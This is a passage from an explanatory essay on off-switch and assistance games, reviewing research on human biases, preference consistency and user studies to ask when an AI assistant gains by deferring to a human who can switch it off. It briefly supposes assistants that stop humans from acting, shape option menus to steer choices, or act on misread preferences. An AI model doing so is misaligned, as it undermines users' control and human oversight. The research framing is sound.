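which holds for t up to about 28. For the range from −10 to 90 the limit is about 7, and for −1 to 99 it is 0.7. In each case, the obvious choices have to begin at roughly 70 percent of the worst loss the assistant considers possible. An unsure assistant can therefore defer to someone about whom it assumes very little. A confident one needs her to be reliable even about hotels that hardly matter.

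The assumption helps least with plans that people cannot easily assess. A checkmate in one move is obvious to any chess player, but the consequences of a plan to change the climate may be obvious only to the machine that made it. The assistant would then have to extrapolate from the obvious cases, which requires a fuller model of how people fail.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a program could learn a model of human biases in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They begin with a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month before the deadline and still misses it. People recognize that she underestimated the work. A program that assumed a different bias might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete her draft to give her more writing to do.

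To avoid the impossibility result, Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, because someone who always maximizes her reward is still indistinguishable from someone who always minimizes the negative of that reward. They therefore also assume either that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that she is close to optimal.

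They tested both on grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. The simulated demonstrators included one optimal and five biased planners, plus a noisy version of each. Two of the biased planners discounted the future hyperbolically, one looked only a few steps ahead, and two misjudged the chance of slipping. A neural network served as the planner, and the program adjusted it to fit 8,000 demonstrations. Shah and colleagues then measured how much of the possible reward someone would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred reward function.

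| What the program does | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes the demonstrator is optimal | 67% |
| Assumes the demonstrator is noisily rational | 80% |
| Learns the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learns the planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Learns them together without that start | 3% |

The bottom row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Without a starting assumption that people are nearly optimal, the program inferred almost useless rewards but predicted behavior better. In new grids with the walls moved, it predicted 72 percent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64 percent for the version that started from an optimal planner. Judging the programs by their predictions would therefore have favored the one that learned almost nothing useful about what the demonstrator wanted.

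Learning the bias therefore worked better than assuming the wrong one, but neural networks are imperfect planners. With an exact planning algorithm instead of the network, the program achieved 98 percent for an optimal demonstrator, compared with about 87 percent for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

Their full results are more favorable to learning than that. The exact algorithm, which assumed optimality, did very well with four of the five biased demonstrators when they made no random errors. It achieved only 9 percent with a noisily rational demonstrator, and its average over all twelve demonstrators was 72 percent, well below the learned planners. Its difficulty was mostly with noise. The biases were fairly harmless, because a demonstrator who takes a detour but ends up at the best square still reveals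 where that square is.

Nobody has 7,000 tasks in which a real person's reward function is known for certain. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were simple and simulated, and that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. Those differences matter for shutdown because a planner learned from Alice's hotel bookings may not describe how she behaves when a machine alarms her. Designers would need cases in which a machine had alarmed her and they already knew whether she was right to press the switch.

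### Models of the mind and shared judgments

Russell proposes relying on psychology. Lee Sedol presumably wanted to beat AlphaGo, the program that defeated him at Go. An observer that assumed he was perfectly rational would conclude from his losing moves that he wanted to lose. To avoid this mistake, the observer has to know what a human player can calculate. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Russell as writing that robots can learn from nonrational behavior "only with the aid of much better cognitive models of humans".

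He thinks the largest departure from rationality is that people choose within a hierarchy of commitments. During the Future of Life Institute interview, he could have traded stocks or set fire to the building for the insurance money, but he considered only how to answer the question. An observer who assumed he had weighed all his options would draw strange conclusions about his attitude to money.

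Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest a general principle for building these models, which is to treat people as resource-rational. This means that much apparent irrationality comes from using limited time and thought sensibly. Acting out of habit, for instance, saves the effort of planning. They think this assumption may avoid the problem that simplicity could not. It does make the anti-rational planner implausible, since nobody would spend effort finding the best option in order to avoid it.

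But resource rationality alone doesn't rule out the possibility that a person wants to do exactly what she does, because acting on such wants would take hardly any thought. The assistant also needs to assume limits on what people can want. Armstrong and Mindermann considered a related approach, which explains biases as good uses of limited computation in the environments where humans evolved. They judged it extremely difficult in practice and objected that it equates human goals with those of evolution.

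People interpret one another without any such theory. The logical possibility of a reversed Kasparov does not worry Russell because, he says, we infer each other's preferences reasonably well all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people's judgments often agree. Their theorem also applies to human observers, so they conclude that people must share normative assumptions not learned from observation. Designers could try to identify these assumptions and give them to the assistant.

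An assistant that inherits people's shared assumptions would misread Alice about as often as another person would, which is far better than the theorem alone suggests. But people agree most when the choice is obvious. They split almost evenly over whether the walker in Evans and colleagues' experiment preferred donuts or the café. The assistant will inherit these disagreements too, so someone will have to decide whose judgment it follows.

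### When there is no reward function to find

So far we have assumed that Alice has a true reward function, however hard it is to identify. Some critics deny this. Their usual example is a person who cannot measure her values against each other.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and still not regard them as equally good. The researchers call this a preferential gap.

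Slightly improving one option shows the difference between being unable to rank two options and valuing them equally. Suppose Alice cannot rank a quiet hotel against a central one. Adding free breakfast makes the quiet hotel better, but she still cannot rank the two. If this meant the hotels were equal in value, the central hotel would have to equal the quiet one both with and without breakfast. No assignment of numbers allows that, because the quiet hotel is better with breakfast.

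An assistant that assumes noisy rationality would still assign each hotel a value. Suppose it sees her choose the quiet hotel with breakfast over the one without 95 percent of the time, and choose the central hotel half the time when it is paired with either of the others. If β is 10 and the assistant sees equally many choices of each kind, it will conclude that the central hotel is worth about 6.6 more than the plain quiet one and 6.6 less than the one with breakfast. These values fit her choices poorly, since they predict that she would choose the hotel with breakfast over the central one 66 percent of the time, and she does so only half the time. But more data of the same kind would make the assistant more certain of the values, and eventually it would book the hotel with breakfast without asking.

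*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues on similar grounds that preference data cannot reveal people's values where they have no preference. That claim is too strong if the data includes small improvements, because the even split both with and without breakfast is a sign of a gap. But the assistant can interpret the split this way only if it allows for gaps, which the assistant in a standard assistance game does not.

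*The Specification Trap* goes further, arguing that if values are incommensurable, the true utility function that the assistant tries to estimate does not exist and "there is no right weighting to know". The usual technical remedy is to keep several values separate and rule out only options that are worse on all of them. The paper rejects this too, because the system must still choose among the options that remain. It can apply hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time, but the paper says that asking every time does not scale.

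### Whether a partial ordering is enough

Deference requires much less than a complete ranking. When Alice decides whether to press the switch, she only has to compare the plan with switching off. She may be unable to rank ten hotels against each other and still know that all ten are better than sleeping at the station. Any reward function that ranks the plan correctly against switching off is enough for the off-switch game, even if its other values are arbitrary.

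Suppose the assistant uses an approximate reward function. Alice's choices agree with its sign for hotels worth more than t or less than −t, and for those in between she is equally likely to allow the plan or switch the assistant off. For the three flat ranges used here, the assistant gains by asking as long as t is smaller than the worst loss it considers possible, because Alice would then certainly refuse the worst hotels. This means t must be below 40, 10 and 1 for the three ranges, respectively.

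This calculation counts half of her choices inside the gap as mistakes, although she would not consider any of them mistaken. An assistant that respected the gap would compare outcomes case by case. When a rational Alice refuses a plan clearly worse than switching off, deferring gives her a better outcome than acting. When she refuses a plan she cannot rank against switching off, deferring gives her an outcome no worse in her own view. So acting without her is never better and sometimes worse. This argument holds only if she makes no errors and the assistant does not average over cases using any single set of weights. The result that Benavoli and colleagues proved for people who may decline to compare options has the same limitation.

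An off switch also answers part of the objection in *The Specification Trap*. Asking a person to settle every conflict between values would take too long, but the switch doesn't require that, because she can leave it alone until something alarms her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still consider reward functions adequate in narrow contexts where people are willing to trade their values off, such as buying groceries and planning travel, so the standard model should work for Alice's hotel. They also allow that uncertainty about the utility function may keep a more general system safe. They are concerned about assistants that work across a person's whole life. Such an assistant might steer her toward a career because its reward function ranks that career highest, before she has formed a preference herself.

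For these systems, they recommend representations that allow gaps, such as rewards with several components or a range of values instead of a single number. They also suggest modeling human decisions in three steps. A person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs those values against each other as far as she can in that context, and then decides. They propose aligning general assistants with the norms of a good assistant instead of a user's preferences. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* replies that those norms can also conflict in incommensurable ways.

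A partial ordering cannot represent circular preferences. Suppose Alice prefers plan A to plan B, plan B to switching the assistant off, and switching it off to plan A. If the assistant proposes A, she switches it off. If it proposes B and then offers to replace B with A, she approves both times and ends up with A. Designers could remove the contradiction by treating all three options as incomparable, but then her refusal of A would no longer count as a preference. The assistant defers to her at every step in both cases, and whether she gets plan A depends only on which plan it proposes first.

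## How consistent real human choices are

Whether people have anything like a single reward function is partly an empirical question. Economists study it by giving someone many related choices and checking whether a single ranking could explain them all.

### Testing whether any reward function fits

Suppose Alice divides points between a blue account and a red one, and a coin toss then decides which account pays out. In the first round, her budget buys 100 blue points, 50 red points, or a mixture. She takes 20 blue and 40 red. In the second round, the prices are reversed, so her budget buys 50 blue, 100 red, or a mixture. She takes 45 blue and 10 red.

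| | Cost of 20 blue and 40 red | Cost of 45 blue and 10 red |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 100% of her budget (her choice) | 65% |
| Second round | 80% | 100% of her budget (her choice) |

In the first round, she could have bought the second mixture and still had 35 percent of her budget left for more points. If she likes points, choosing the first mixture instead means that she prefers it. By the same reasoning, her choice in the second round implies that she prefers the second mixture.

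The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out contradictions of this kind, including those that run through a chain of choices. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices from budgets like these satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function that increases with points explains them all. Alice's two choices violate GARP, so no such function explains them.

Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious the contradictions are. To calculate it, we shrink every budget by the same factor and work out what the person could have afforded, lowering the factor until no contradiction is left. For Alice, a factor just below 80 percent is enough, because 20 blue and 40 red is then unaffordable in the second round. Her score is therefore 0.80, the larger of the two cost ratios. A perfectly consistent person scores 1.

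In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave this task to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 choices from randomly drawn budgets and was paid for one of them, at €0.25 a point. The average score was 0.881, compared with 0.659 for simulated people who chose at random. About 23 percent of participants never contradicted themselves and 45 percent scored above 0.95, a common threshold for near-consistency, but a tenth scored below 0.68. On average, dropping fewer than three of a participant's 25 choices left a set that some utility function fits.

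Older, poorer and less educated participants scored a few points lower on consistency. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 percent more household wealth on average, even among people with similar incomes and education. This suggests that the score reflects something about how people make decisions outside the experiment, although a correlation cannot show that consistency made anyone richer.

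### What a high score leaves out

High scores mean little if the test is weak. If two budget lines never cross, choices from them can't contradict each other. Alice's two lines do cross, but someone who picked a random point on each would still pass eight times out of nine. Choi and colleagues used a much stronger test, since all of their simulated random choosers contradicted themselves at least once over the 25 rounds.

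Even a strong test cannot detect a bias that never changes. Someone who put everything into the blue account every time would score a perfect 1, because her choices fit a preference for blue points. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay out, so whenever blue points cost more, she gets fewer points than the other account would give her at the same odds. Choi and colleagues checked for this by adding a mirror image of every choice, with the accounts swapped, so that favoring the more expensive account always produces a contradiction. This lowered the average score from 0.881 to 0.733. Alice would also pass the ordinary test if she always forgot the taxi fare when comparing hotels, and an assistant would still misjudge what she wants.

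A low score is also ambiguous. Choi and colleagues list slips, miscalculations, framing, rules of thumb and shifting reference points as possible causes. The index shows how much money the contradictions involve but not whether they would average out over many choices, which matters for an assistant that treats them as random noise.

### Choosing in circles

Circular choices would be the clearest sign that someone has no reward function. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reported that people make them consistently and predictably under certain conditions. He used five gambles in which the prize fell slightly as the chance of winning rose. In 2007 dollars, they ran from a 7 in 24 chance of $28 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. Someone who ignores small differences in probability will take the larger prize whenever she compares neighboring gambles. But she may take the smaller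 prize when she compares the first and last gambles, because the difference in probability is then too large to ignore.

Tversky showed each pair of gambles 20 times and counted a gamble as preferred if the participant chose it more than half the time. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that this method mistakes changing preferences for circular ones. In its example, an academic adviser always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to where she is teaching that day. On Mondays she ranks the places A, B, C, on Wednesdays B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Over the term she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, although her preferences are not circular on any day.

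They propose a different test. Whenever someone ranks A above B and B above C, she must also rank A above C, so the probabilities of her choices have to satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The adviser passes with a total of exactly 1. A colleague who chose A over B and B over C 90 percent of the time each, but A over C only 70 percent of the time, would fail with a total of 1.1, even though his majority choices rank A above B above C.

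Tversky had selected his eight participants from 18 volunteers because they seemed to choose in circles, but only one failed the test by a statistically significant margin. Regenwetter and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with 18 unselected students and three sets of gambles, one of which had prizes such as coffees and movie rentals. Two of the 54 sets of choices failed significantly, about as many as chance would produce, and both came from the same student.

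This is good evidence that circular preferences are uncommon, but much weaker evidence that preferences are stable. The test allows any mixture of the 120 possible rankings of five gambles, so someone who drew a new ranking at random before every choice would pass. An assistant that assumed the adviser had fixed preferences plus noise would conclude that she liked the three places equally. If it always booked the same place, that place would be the nearest one on one day in three. Participants also had to pick one gamble from each pair, so nobody could report being unable to compare them.

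The dispute is not over. A Bayesian reanalysis of Tversky's data supported his conclusion, although Regenwetter and colleagues object that it did not consider mixtures of rankings. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries to produce cycles and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern, even after considering noisy but transitive preferences as an explanation.

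Their design uses the fact that "usually pays more" can itself be circular. Take three lotteries with equally likely prizes:

- A pays $2, $4 or $9.
- B pays $1, $6 or $8.
- C pays $3, $5 or $7.

If someone plays both lotteries in a pair, A pays more than B five times in nine, B pays more than C five times in nine, and C pays more than A five times in nine. A person who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. She loses nothing on average, because all three lotteries have an expected value of $5. Such menus may be rare in ordinary life, but an assistant that decides which options to show people could find them while searching for menus that lead people to make the choices it predicts.

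### How well noise predicts choices

Noisy rationality can be a useful model without being exactly right. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices in 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles, and used neural networks to find the best version of each of several theories. These included noisy rationality, with whatever utility function fitted best, and prospect theory, in which people also distort probabilities. The researchers tested each model on problems they had not used to fit it.

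| Model | Problems where it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Noisy rationality | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | 82.3% |
| Mixture that switches between theories | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.8% |

By this measure, noisy rationality does nearly as well as anything else, and the best model removes less than a fifth of its mistakes. But an assistant needs to predict how likely people are to make each choice, as well as which choice most will make. Squared error, which measures how far the predicted share of people choosing each gamble is from the actual share, differs more between models. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) compared several models on 48 new problems from a prediction competition. Prospect theory without noise had a mean squared error of 0.141, equivalent to missing the share by about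 37 percentage points. Adding noise made the largest difference, cutting the error to 0.020, or 14 points. BEAST, a model with a better account of how people think, halved that to 0.010, or 10 points.

BEAST sums the difference in the gambles' expected values, the difference in a few outcomes that the person imagines for each gamble, and random noise. The imagined outcomes are partly biased, which lets the model reproduce 14 well-documented anomalies, according to *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025).

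The ranking of models depends on the data. BEAST did worse than the best neural network on the larger dataset of Peterson and colleagues. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) report in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* that a hybrid of BEAST and machine learning later beat neural networks and dozens of behavioral models on two large datasets. *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models* (2022) reports that the best models cut prospect theory's error by nearly half in one dataset, while in another no model could have cut it by more than about 5 percent.

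Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, asked whether apparent noise in people's choices might come from simple rules, such as choosing by the most striking difference between two payoffs or by the most likely payoff. Among 686 people who each made at least 400 choices, 61.5 percent followed such rules more closely than noisy prospect theory would predict, and 52.9 percent more closely than BEAST would. A stricter check, which also allowed for the particular problems each person saw, lowered the first figure to 23 percent. The average excess was only 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was smaller in two other datasets. Many people's errors therefore seem to have some structure that these models miss, but not much.

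*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduces Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur predicts the behavior of new participants better than existing cognitive models. An assistant could use such a model to anticipate Alice's refusals, but Shah and colleagues found that a program may predict choices well and still infer little about what the person wants.

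### Errors that noise does not explain

The Allais paradox is the clearest example of behavior that noisy rationality cannot reproduce. In one version, most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four. For any utility function, this also divides the difference in expected utility by four. A noisily rational person who favored the $3,000 in the first pair would choose more randomly in the second, but at any level of noise she would still choose the $3,000 gamble more than half the time.

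The way a question is asked can also reverse the preference a person expresses. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, found that the amount to win is the main influence on the price people put on a bet, but not on which of two bets they choose. A person might choose a 90 percent chance of $10 over a 10 percent chance of $90, yet name a higher price for the second. An assistant that learned from her prices would rank the two bets in the opposite order from one that learned from her choices.

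Context also affects choices. Peterson and colleagues got their largest improvement in prediction from letting the value of one gamble depend on what the other gamble offered. In their mixture model, people weigh losses more heavily than gains in some problems and equally in others, depending mostly on the best and worst possible outcomes. Loss aversion could be part of someone's reward function, but a reward function that depends only on outcomes cannot represent loss aversion that changes with the available options.

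These lottery experiments provide little evidence about time-inconsistency, because participants do not choose between money now and money later. The walker who planned to eat at the café but ended up in the donut shop could still make perfectly consistent choices between gambles.

### From small gambles to an off switch

People in these experiments look noisily rational, with systematic biases that depend on context, and rarely seem to have circular preferences. This is moderately good news for deference, because an assistant's incentive to defer weakens more slowly under noisy rationality than under other kinds of random error. The biases are a bigger problem for an assistant that learns from past choices and treats all human error as random.

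People may also make some errors at a constant rate. When one gamble is better than another in every respect, the mixture model of Peterson and colleagues predicts that people choose the worse one at a fixed rate, whatever the amounts. The fixed rate is a simplifying assumption, not an empirical finding. BEAST, by contrast, reduces the noise in such cases, as *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* describes.

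Even a low rate of errors unrelated to the stakes, such as those caused by inattention, would matter to a confident assistant. In the example of the hotel worth between −10 and 90, if Alice is noisily rational with a β of 3, she misjudges about 4 percent of hotels. This reduces the assistant's incentive to ask her by only a quarter. If she also gives the wrong answer 0.9 percent of the time through such errors, the rest of the incentive disappears.

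Researchers cannot tell from existing data how large this element is. To measure an error rate of 1.2 percent to within half a percentage point, an experimenter would need about 1,800 choices from one person, all with a known right answer. Participants in the Dutch experiment made 25 choices each, and most choices between gambles have no right answer that everyone would accept.

Another difficulty is that the stakes were small. The most anyone could win in the Dutch experiment was €25. If choices at that scale fitted a β of €1, the formula would predict a mistake about once in 22,000 decisions with €10 at stake, and less than once in a billion billion with €50 at stake. Nobody is that reliable, so at some point mistakes must stop getting rarer as fast as the formula predicts. Experiments with small sums cannot show where that happens, but the case for relying on a human to stop a dangerous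 system depends on it.

Deciding whether to stop a powerful system would also differ from the choices in most of these experiments. Participants read the probabilities and payoffs on a screen, had nobody trying to persuade them, and made many similar choices in which a mistake lost them a few euros. A person at an off switch may have to judge a plan she doesn't understand, using information supplied by the system, and she may get only one chance. Sums of money are also unusually easy to compare, so consistent choices between them are weak evidence that someone could rank outcomes that involve trade-offs between safety and freedom, or between her own interests and other people's.

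## Experiments with human users

Experiments with gambles involve no assistant, so they cannot show how well one would handle people's mistakes. Other researchers have given people an assistant and a task, and most measured how quickly or how well people did the task and whether they liked the help.

### Building houses in Minecraft

The most ambitious of these experiments used the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues designed. A player builds a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, following a translucent outline that only she can see. The assistant sees the grid and her actions. They earn a point for every block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose one for every mistake. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

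A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, produced an assistant that hardly helped. The assistant shares a reward with the player, so its score depended heavily on what the player did. What it learned most clearly early in training was that placing blocks tends to lose points, so it built almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by stopping the human from acting so that it can do the work itself.

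The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next, and a search algorithm to plan with these predictions. With a simulated player, the assistant built 27 percent of the house and reduced the number of blocks the player had to place or break from 200 to 158.

The assistant trains with a simulated player, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such players. Two pursued the reward directly, and one of these was approximately noisily rational. Three imitated recordings of five people building houses over 18 sessions. The other three combined imitation with planning. The table shows four of the players.

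| Simulated player | Error in predicting real players' actions | House finished after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisily rational | 12.2 | 96% | 99% |
| Near-optimal planner | 6.9 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.9 | 17% | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 2.0 | 44% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% |

The error here is cross-entropy. In its usual units, an error of 12.2 means that the model gave a typical human action a probability of about 1 in 200,000, and an error of 2.0 means a probability of about 1 in 7.

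Laidlaw and colleagues then trained one assistant with each of the eight simulated players and tested every assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with the two players that directly pursued the reward did worst, and those trained with players that combined imitation with planning did best. Laidlaw and colleagues see this result as a problem with modeling people as rational or noisily rational.

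The result does count against the noisily rational player they used, but that player had far too little noise. The game has a little over 20,000 possible actions, so choosing uniformly at random would give each a probability of about 1 in 20,000, ten times what this model assigned to a typical human action. A noisier version would have predicted people's actions better, though it might have built too slowly.

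Laidlaw and colleagues tested an AssistanceZero assistant, trained with one of the players that combined imitation with planning, with 16 human participants. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. Nobody told them which helper they had. They rated the helpfulness of the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone.

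Recordings of five people were enough to train an assistant that was useful to 16 others, at least for this task. The ranking of human models is less certain, because only one of the AssistanceZero assistants worked with real people. The task also removed some difficulties that worry critics. Participants could look at the outline of the house whenever they liked, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted or choose between values they could not compare.

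### Language models that ask questions

An assistant that talks to people needs a human model that can reply. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) used one language model to play the user while they trained another to ask questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs and removed up to 15 details from each. The assistant saw the shortened description and could ask about the missing details. Its reward was the share of those details it included in its final description.

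This setup is very close to an assistance game with a fixed human model. The simulated user was supposed to answer truthfully and never volunteer anything, so her only weakness was limited patience in some versions. With a patient user and one question per missing detail, the trained assistant recovered 78 percent of the details, up from 28 percent before training. Without any questions, it recovered about 14 percent both before and after training, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

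In the study, 76 people played 456 rounds in total. In each round, a participant saw a picture, wrote a request for one like it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they wanted. Each participant had the trained assistant in half of their rounds and the untrained one in the other half.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per round | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time per round | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
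| Gain in the picture's similarity to the target | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

Both gains are small, since the similarity scale only goes up to 1. The trained assistant's questions were also about 21 words longer, and people wrote longer answers to them. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that similarity does not show whether people were more satisfied with the result.

Real people stopped sooner when the questions were better, perhaps because they felt they had said enough, whereas the simulated user's patience did not depend on the quality of the questions. Training with an impatient simulated user did not help. When the test user was also impatient, the assistant trained this way recovered 66 percent of the details, compared with 69 percent for the one trained with a patient user.

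The study with people tested how the assistant chose questions but not how it chose when to stop, because it kept asking until the participant ended the round or reached the limit. In simulations where the assistant could choose when to stop, it usually stopped too early.

Other work on assistants that ask questions also relies on simulated users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made their test more realistic by giving the assistant a model of the user that differed from the simulated user it talked to. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) describes a check on the simulation in which real people replace the simulated user in a shopping task.

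### How questions affect people's judgment

Answering questions about their preferences can change how carefully people check the recommendations they receive. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences for each decision. Everyone then received recommendations prepared in advance. Two of the three broke a stated requirement. One recommended lock, for example, would take two weeks to install when the deadline was one week. Participants could accept each recommendation or ask for changes.

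| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Part of this difference may be harmless. Recommendations made after questions matched people's answers, while those made without questions matched people's tastes only by chance, so people who had answered questions had less to change. But those people also identified only 23 percent of flaws on topics the assistant had asked about, compared with 37 percent on topics it had not. After answering a question about installation, they seem to have trusted what the assistant said about installation.

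These percentages are a rare measurement of how real people approve and reject an assistant's proposals, so we can use them in the off-switch game, counting any request for a change as a refusal. As before, G and L are the probability-weighted gain and loss from a plan. Waiting for approval is better than acting without it if the part of L that refusals prevent is larger than the part of G that they forgo.

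Without questions, people refused 61 percent of the flawed recommendations and 39 percent of the correct ones, so L would have to be at least 64 percent of G. After questions, they refused 48 percent of the flawed ones and 24 percent of the correct ones, which lowered that minimum to 50 percent. Asking questions therefore gives this assistant more reason to let people decide, even though it makes people less likely to refuse a flawed recommendation.

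The calculation makes people look less reliable than they were, because some of their objections to correct recommendations were about taste. The stakes were also low, since nobody had to live with the lock or take the trip. Zheng and colleagues also did not test an assistance game, because their assistant calculated nothing. But the finding matters for any assistant that asks for information first and approval later, because its questions may improve the plan section by section while making the user's approval a weaker check on it.

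### Partners in a kitchen

Several older experiments tested whether an assistant with a better model of humans is a better partner. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah, Ho et al., 2019) introduced a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and serve soup. Both cooks know the goal, so the assistant does not have to learn a reward function. The difficulty is predicting what the other cook will do.

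AI cooks trained with copies of themselves played very well together, but when paired with a model that imitated people, they did much worse than cooks trained to play with that model. The pattern was the same with real people, though weaker. Carroll and colleagues attribute the advantage of the cooks trained with the human model to their ability to adapt to their partner. They also tested a planning algorithm, and giving it a human model helped only when that model exactly matched its simulated partner.

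Later work relied less on a single model of people. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an AI cook to handle many ways of sharing the work. In a study with 25 people, it scored higher in one kitchen than an expert human partner did on average. Participants in *CooT* (2025) played the same game with seven AI partners in each of three kitchens.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) brings the game closer to an assistance game by considering cooks with tastes of their own. Suppose a player dislikes onions and makes only tomato soup. An AI cook that has trained only with partners who pursue the highest score may add onions to the player's tomatoes, which makes the soup worthless. The proposed solution is to train the AI with partners who have many different tastes, including tastes that lower the score.

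### Risk and habits

Researchers have added biases to robots' models of humans, including people's attitude to risk. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) gives the example of choosing between $100 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, but people tend to take the $100. A noisily rational person who cared only about average winnings would take the gamble more often than not. The paper replaces the noisily rational model with a version of prospect theory. In its user studies, the new model predicted people's risky choices more accurately, and robots that used it worked with people more safely and efficiently.

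This shows that correcting a known bias can help in practice, but designers have to know which bias to correct. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, tried to avoid needing to know this. The usual noisily rational model treats each mistake as independent of the last. Their model assumes that a person has an overall way of behaving, which may include consistent mistakes, and that better ways of behaving are more common than worse ones. After seeing someone take the long way around the kitchen, the assistant can expect her to do it again.

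This model predicted people's behavior and worked for human-AI collaboration as well as models that imitate human data, and it needed far less of that data. But as with Alice's forgotten taxi fares, predicting a habit does not show whether it is a mistake or a preference.

### People who teach and people who just act

Someone who knows that a robot is watching may behave differently in order to teach it. Suppose a robot thinks walking on the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and a person takes a paved path when a route across the grass would have been just as good. If the robot assumes she is simply going where she wants to go, it expects her to take the paved path half the time when grass is allowed, so it concludes there is a two-thirds chance that grass is forbidden. If it assumes she is teaching, it expects her to walk on the grass whenever this is allowed, so it becomes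 certain that grass is forbidden.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is safer for a robot to assume that people are literal, meaning they simply pursue the goal, or pedagogic, meaning they also try to teach the robot. They proved that, in any game with a shared payoff, a robot that wrongly assumes a person is literal does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes a person is pedagogic.

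The proof has two steps. By definition, a teacher does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person would. And the literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal person, so a robot that expects a teacher cannot do better with that person. The first mismatch, a teacher with a literal robot, therefore does at least as well as the second, a literal person with a robot that expects a teacher.

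The experiment used recordings of 60 people walking across a grid. The goal was worth 10 points, and each of three tile colors was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own walk. Others knew that a learner would study their route, and they received the learner's points as well. As expected, the robot that assumed people were teaching did worst with people who were not. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, but that difference was not statistically significant.

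One reason is that people asked to teach do not always do so. The teaching model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70 percent of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mix, the robot that assumed people were teaching fell to 90 percent accuracy, while the literal robot was hardly affected. This drop was too small to explain the results with real people, so the real people must also have differed from the teaching model in some other way.

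Milli and Dragan then gave the robot a mixed model that fitted the participants' behavior much better, but it did not infer the reward function any more accurately. They prove with a small example that a model can predict behavior better and still be worse for inferring what people want. In the example, the better model makes the observed behavior four times as probable, but it gives the correct goals a combined probability of 12.5 percent, compared with 14.8 percent for the worse model. (The paper prints one exponent too high in the second figure, which would reverse the comparison.)

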